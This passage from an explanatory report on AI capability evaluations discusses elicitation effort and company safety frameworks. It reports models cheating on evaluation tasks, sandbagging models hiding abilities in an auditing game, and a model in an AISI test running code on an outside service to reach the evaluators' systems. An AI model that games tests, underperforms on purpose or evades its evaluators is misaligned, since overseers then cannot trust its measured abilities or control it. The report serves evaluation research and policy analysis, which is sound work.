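| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability on at least some tasks, since a model may take a shortcut through a task it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success treats the model as able to solve every task it cheated on, which probably overstates its ability by much more. Discarding the runs, which seems neutral, left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

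The choice also changes how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

Although METR had no robust estimate, it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own evidence.

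### How more effort can inflate a score

More runs give a model more chances to cheat as well as to succeed. Suppose it honestly solves a hard task once in 1,000 runs. It also tries to cheat in 100 of those runs and gets a passing score by cheating in 20, and the testers catch 18 of the 20. They then record three successes, two of them false. Two false successes matter a lot when the threshold depends on a rare success, though they would hardly matter if the model had solved the task 200 times.

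A longer or harder test can have the same effect if the model has no honest way to complete the task. In one AISI test, a mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A larger token budget could not have revealed more skill at the intended task, but it would have allowed more attempts to get around it.

Fine-tuning can also raise a score beyond the ability it was supposed to uncover. In the auditing game, the password raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 13 percentage points, while training on one demonstration raised it by 35. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after training. They could win by copying the demonstrated moves, because the opponent always played the same way.

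The training procedure contributed too. The blue team trained each model on its one example many times and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Reporting the score on a separate test set would avoid this.

### What should count as a success

Even under the maximum standard, finding the answer in the evaluation software should not count as solving the task. The model might be unable to solve it honestly with any amount of effort, and a real target has no hidden answer file. The best response is to fix the task and run it again. If there is no time for that, METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is a sensible default for the main score, as long as the evaluator says the result may be too low and also reports the score with cheating counted as success.

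Under the realistic-effort standard, a run that breaks the test's rules should still count if an attacker could use the same route against the real target. A criminal has no reason to respect the scope of an exercise and may reach a company through a neighbouring computer. If the route exists only because of how the testers built their network, the run doesn't show that the model could break into the target, though it may still be evidence of hacking skill.

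The two standards can differ on whether to count an ability that appears after fine-tuning. Under the maximum standard, it counts if the model also succeeds on fresh tasks, because more training is just more elicitation. Under the realistic-effort standard, it counts for misuse only if the attacker could do similar training or get the same result in another way. But if the concern is what the model might do by itself, one demonstration that brings out an ability the model already has should count against it, regardless of an attacker's access or budget.

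That still doesn't require an unlimited search. Testers can try to remove any sandbagging and then measure the model with the resources it could obtain by itself. This measurement would exclude abilities the model would gain only after months of further training by experts, unless it could arrange that training itself.

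## What company frameworks and official rules ask for

Developers set out how hard they will test their models in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. These policies also define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that go with them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, but only seven promise to work at eliciting a model's abilities in testing: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

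The other two companies with thresholds, Magic and xAI, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Magic promised to adopt a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Without a rule about elicitation effort, a company can stay under such a threshold for longer just by using a poor scaffold or a small token budget.

### Whose effort counts

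Most of the companies promise something narrower than eliciting a model's "full capabilities", though METR describes all seven promises that way. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft refer to an attacker, as Anthropic did until February 2026. OpenAI tries to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. Meta gives the model tools and scaffolds that a particular attacker might use. It may also consider the cost of the attack and whether the attacker could get computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory.

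Google DeepMind gives the model "appropriate scaffolding" so that its tests resemble the systems people will probably build with it. This is a different standard from matching an attacker, because ordinary product makers have no reason to train away a model's refusals or spend months looking for a jailbreak. The company does consider attackers in its thresholds, one of which concerns help for "low to medium resourced actors" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. But in its passage on elicitation, it does not tie testers' effort to those actors, although its own researchers proposed matching a motivated bad actor.

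Amazon comes closest to the maximum standard, promising "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of what its models can do. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, aims to optimise performance and overcome refusals. But if one of its models scores lower on public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This presumption is only as reliable as the other company's elicitation, and it assumes that both models would gain about as much from further elicitation.

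Two of these companies changed their documents in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February and has revised it several times since. The latest version, 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. OpenAI (2026) kept its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach and published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it complies with new laws.

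The table covers the passages on evaluation and elicitation in these texts and in the European Union's code of practice. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, it uses the wording METR quoted in December 2025.

| Text | Level of effort | Techniques named | Budget | Allowance for later gains | Open or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" | Highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, best available scaffolds | None | Treats a single round of testing as a lower bound | Adds fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights |
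| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | "state-of-the-art evaluations" | Expert red-teaming, outside evaluations | None | "appropriate safety margins" of unstated size | Safeguards depend on how OpenAI releases the model |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, replaced) | "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" | No refusal training, basic fine-tuning, scaffolds, expert prompting | None | Re-test after six months of better elicitation | Assumes that theft is possible |
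| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No general rule, but thresholds describe the actors | None | None for testing, rough resources for one actor | New risk report every three to six months | Recommends that developers' safety arguments cover theft |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "systems that will likely be produced with the model" | Scaffolds and "other augmentations" | None | New assessment if a later version is materially stronger | No separate rule |
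| Microsoft | Resources "available to actors in threat models" | Fine-tuning on the tested ability, or optimised prompts, scaffolds and tools | None | Check on post-training gains at least every six months | No separate rule |
| Meta | What "a particular threat actor might seek to leverage" | Current tools and scaffolds | None, though Meta may consider the attacker's costs | Considers abilities that could speed up further improvement | Tests reflect the planned release |
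| EU code of practice | "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" | Examples include test-time compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompting | 20 business days for most evaluations, no compute figure | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models | No separate rule for elicitation |

None of the companies specifies a token budget, a number of attempts or a sum of money for elicitation in these passages. Two developers with different token budgets could therefore both claim to have matched a criminal group's effort on a long task like The Last Ones, yet reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

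OpenAI distinguishes open-weight releases most clearly. It would add fine-tuning to its tests if it planned to release a model's weights, and it says that releasing weights or letting customers fine-tune a model can require a new assessment. Meta promises to test for the planned form of release, which should have a similar effect, but it doesn't name the extra techniques that an open release calls for.

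### Extrapolating to an attacker

Microsoft promises that the resources its testers use will be "extrapolated out" to what the attacker has. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy similarly required researchers to have enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. Under rules like these, testers can do less work than an attacker would and estimate what the attacker's extra resources would add.

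This requires an effort curve, though neither company mentions one in the passage, because a team can't project from a result at only one level of effort.

The projection is probably most reliable for token budgets on cyber tasks, where AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. It is much less reliable for other kinds of effort. For example, when Le and colleagues tested changes to a sandbagging model's activations, accuracy stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose suddenly.

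Microsoft also wants testers to connect the model to whatever tools will "maximize its performance", which on its own sounds like the maximum standard. The next sentence is again about the resources of the relevant actors. Testers can satisfy both by trying the best methods they know and then estimating how far a particular actor could get with those methods. But a developer that wanted to do less could read the second sentence as permission to skip any method it thought attackers would not use.

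### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI combines the standards more openly. In the *Preparedness Framework*, it aims to approximate the "full capability" that its assumed adversary could extract, using the best scaffolds available, but it also calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It isn't clear why the result would still be a lower bound if testers had matched everything the adversary could do.

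OpenAI explains that scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. An adversary whose methods match the testers' on the day of the test will have better ones a year later. Read this way, the framework applies the realistic-effort standard to an attacker whose abilities grow, and it requires no claim about what unlimited effort could achieve.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, although a high score on them does not establish that it has. But if a low score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, it cannot rule out a higher ability by itself. OpenAI also needs a safety margin or other evidence, and it mentions both.

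Suppose a developer is worried about any model that could solve 60% of a set of tasks with good elicitation, so it sets its alert threshold at 45% to be safe. A model that scores 42% stays below the threshold, but if somebody later builds a scaffold that adds 20 points, the model reaches 62%. The 15-point margin was enough only if later gains stayed below 15 points. OpenAI promises "appropriate" margins without giving their size, so outsiders cannot check whether they would cover such a gain.

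As a precaution, the company has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This rule shifts the burden of proof towards the developer, as supporters of the maximum standard want, but doesn't require an unlimited search. It works only if testers find reason to doubt that a model is below the threshold, and a badly elicited model that fails every task may give them none.

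Defining the adversary also becomes less useful at higher levels of risk. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's second tier concerns help for novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Its third tier covers help for experts developing a dangerous new threat, but also a model that completes the whole process without human intervention once someone has connected it to the right tools. The top cyber tier also concerns a model that works without human help. In these autonomous cases, the threshold depends on what the model can do once equipped, so testers cannot decide how well to equip it just by matching a human attacker's skill.

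A reader complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework does not discuss the details of OpenAI's capability evaluations. Putting those details in a separate report for each model is sensible, because a suitable scaffold or token budget may be out of date within a year. But the framework could require each report to explain how testers chose the scaffold and token budget.

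### Anthropic's rewrite

Before 2026, Anthropic had one of the most detailed elicitation clauses. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, researchers had to assume that people might jailbreak a model or steal its weights, and therefore to test it without safety training that could hide its abilities. They also had to consider scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

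The main sections of version 3.4 contain no such clause. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry centre on "a strong argument" that the risk is low, and it promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. It publishes its own evidence and reasoning in risk reports every three to six months.

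Safety margins have become less specific too. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a sixfold buffer so that a model could be scaled up between tests without reaching a threshold unnoticed. A later version allowed a model to stay under the existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4 leaves more to the argument in each report.

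But the new policy is more specific about some of the people who might misuse a model. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading international universities. The policy compares the team's situation with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This description is much more useful to testers than "a realistic attacker", but it doesn't tell them how much of the money the team would spend on the model and how much on laboratory work.

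Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a limit on running costs. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at "competitive costs", meaning within a factor of five. If those people cost $1 billion a year, a model that did their work for $4 billion would count. Under a cap of twice the human cost, like the one in METR's 2024 protocol, the same model might run out of budget and fail. The relevant actor here is Anthropic itself, which can spend much more than most attackers and has a strong incentive to elicit the ability well.

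Even without a test, Anthropic would treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research, and if the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. The company would then learn about the ability from people using it successfully. This protects against under-elicitation in tests, but the warning comes later.

The old policy required a comprehensive new assessment when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. The new risk reports cover every publicly deployed model, so older models come up for review regularly. But the new policy does not require testers to repeat each evaluation with the latest methods for every report.

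The rewrite moves the decision about effort from the policy into the individual reports. Anthropic can adapt its methods more quickly and no longer has to follow a clause that may not suit a new threat, but outsiders have less of a prior commitment to compare the reports with. External reviewers could make up for some of this, since Anthropic wants reviewers who know how dangerous-capability evaluations can mislead. However, the policy makes external review automatic only when a report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

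### The European code and California's law

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. According to METR, which quotes the provision on elicitation, the code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation. They can do this by fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adjusting the model's test-time compute, rate limits, scaffold and tools.

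"State of the art" is a different measure from an attacker's budget. It is far beyond what an amateur could do with a chatbot, but it may still fall short of what a government with secret methods could do. It also changes over time, so a scaffold that was state of the art in 2025 might be inadequate in 2026, even if the wording of the code and the threat stay the same.

The phrase is probably easier to apply to techniques than to quantities. Experts can often agree that a competent cyber evaluation gives the model a command line and a way to manage long runs. They may disagree about whether the model should get 10 million tokens or 100 million, especially if performance is still improving at both.

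The code is also more explicit about sandbagging than the company passages that METR quotes. It requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives them during an evaluation. Taylor and colleagues' auditing game showed that using a version of the model without refusals, as OpenAI and Anthropic did to meet their own rules, may not be enough for this.

The code allows lighter evaluations between full assessments, and these don't have to meet the elicitation standard. Signatories can choose what triggers them, such as elapsed time, training compute or inference compute. A developer could therefore run a quick check when customers start giving its model much larger token budgets. The developer has to carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and has to update its report if something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

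California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. METR lists no provision of the act that sets how much elicitation developers must do.

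A company's own wording can still matter under the act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. An investigator can check a promise to use the "best presently-available scaffolds", whereas a promise of "appropriate" scaffolding is much harder to break. If precise promises carry more legal risk, companies have a reason to make vague ones.

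### How reviewers scored the promises

The same assessment examined twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. To meet one criterion, a company has to justify why its elicitation methods would bring out at least as much capability as potential attackers could with their own resources and methods. Such methods include testing a version of the model that is fine-tuned for the task or one that doesn't refuse requests.

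A second criterion covers capability gains after the evaluation. Companies have to explain how they include these gains in their assessments, how large a margin they leave for them, or both. The reviewers want the margin to be backed by forecasts and to reflect that more inference compute can often improve reasoning models.

| Company | Justification that testers match attackers | Treatment of later gains |
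|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% |
| Anthropic, before the 2026 rewrite | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |

The remaining five companies, the same five that METR lists as having no commitment to elicitation, scored zero on the first criterion. No company scored above 50% on the second, even though OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because of later gains.

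Amazon scored low even though it promises "maximal" evaluations. A standard that sounds demanding gives little assurance if nobody can tell what work it requires. OpenAI's reference to an adversary sounds weaker, but OpenAI also names the settings, scaffold and model version its testers would use.

The reviewers also mix standards. They ask companies to match attackers in their first criterion, and to repeat evaluations regularly with "maximal elicitation" in another. Anthropic scored 100% on the latter and OpenAI scored zero. OpenAI ties new assessments to new models and significant changes, not to a regular interval, so it could test a model thoroughly before release and have no scheduled date for testing it again.

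No company scored above 25% for having independent experts vet its evaluation protocols. This makes the missing budgets more serious, because an expert who reviewed a protocol privately could at least have judged whether the elicitation effort was enough for the attacker in question.

These scores measure what companies promised in their frameworks, and a company may do better or worse in practice. They also predate Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, which no longer has the clause on realistic attackers. That version would probably score lower on the first criterion, even if Anthropic's testers work as hard as before.

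### What companies disclose about their tests

A good policy clause on elicitation doesn't guarantee good elicitation. In October 2024, reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, and its policy page still includes the admission (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had not let the model reason step by step, and some had not used best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts). Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

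That may have been right for models far below the thresholds. Closer to a threshold, leaving out repeated attempts could change the result.

In one area, Anthropic also had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer that its policy required. It said its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind, so it used rough ones. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly because rushed testing had led to worse elicitation. More frequent testing may therefore not be better if each round leaves too little time to prepare the model.

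In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's AI research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. Version 3.0 replaced that policy two weeks later. As models get closer to a threshold, the decision depends more on what testers believe further elicitation would show.

OpenAI faced this problem with Astra in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI based this on experts' assessments and several days of internal evaluations. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level two weeks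 after that.

The early announcement was useful because OpenAI requires safeguards at the Critical level while a model is still in development. The company did not wait until it had measured the most Astra could do. But its decision is compatible with either standard, since OpenAI might have thought that a realistic attacker could already reach the dangerous result, or that its own testers might reach it with more work.

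System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, could make this clearer. In the preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots performance as a curve against reasoning effort, which it defines as how much thinking the model does on a problem. McFadyen and colleagues recommend something similar for token budgets.

But reasoning effort is only one part of elicitation. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a curve of scores against reasoning effort can be far below a model's ability when the scaffold is a poor fit.

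Even if a system card also gave the scaffold, the number of attempts and the model version, readers might not be able to tell which standard the developer applied. Suppose a card reports ten attempts of 50 million tokens each on a model without refusals. The developer might have chosen these limits because a criminal group could afford them, or because its testers had stopped finding improvements. In the first case, a reader can dispute the estimate of the group's resources, while in the second, the reader needs evidence that improvement had really stopped. Readers can't tell which to check unless the developer states its reason for stopping.
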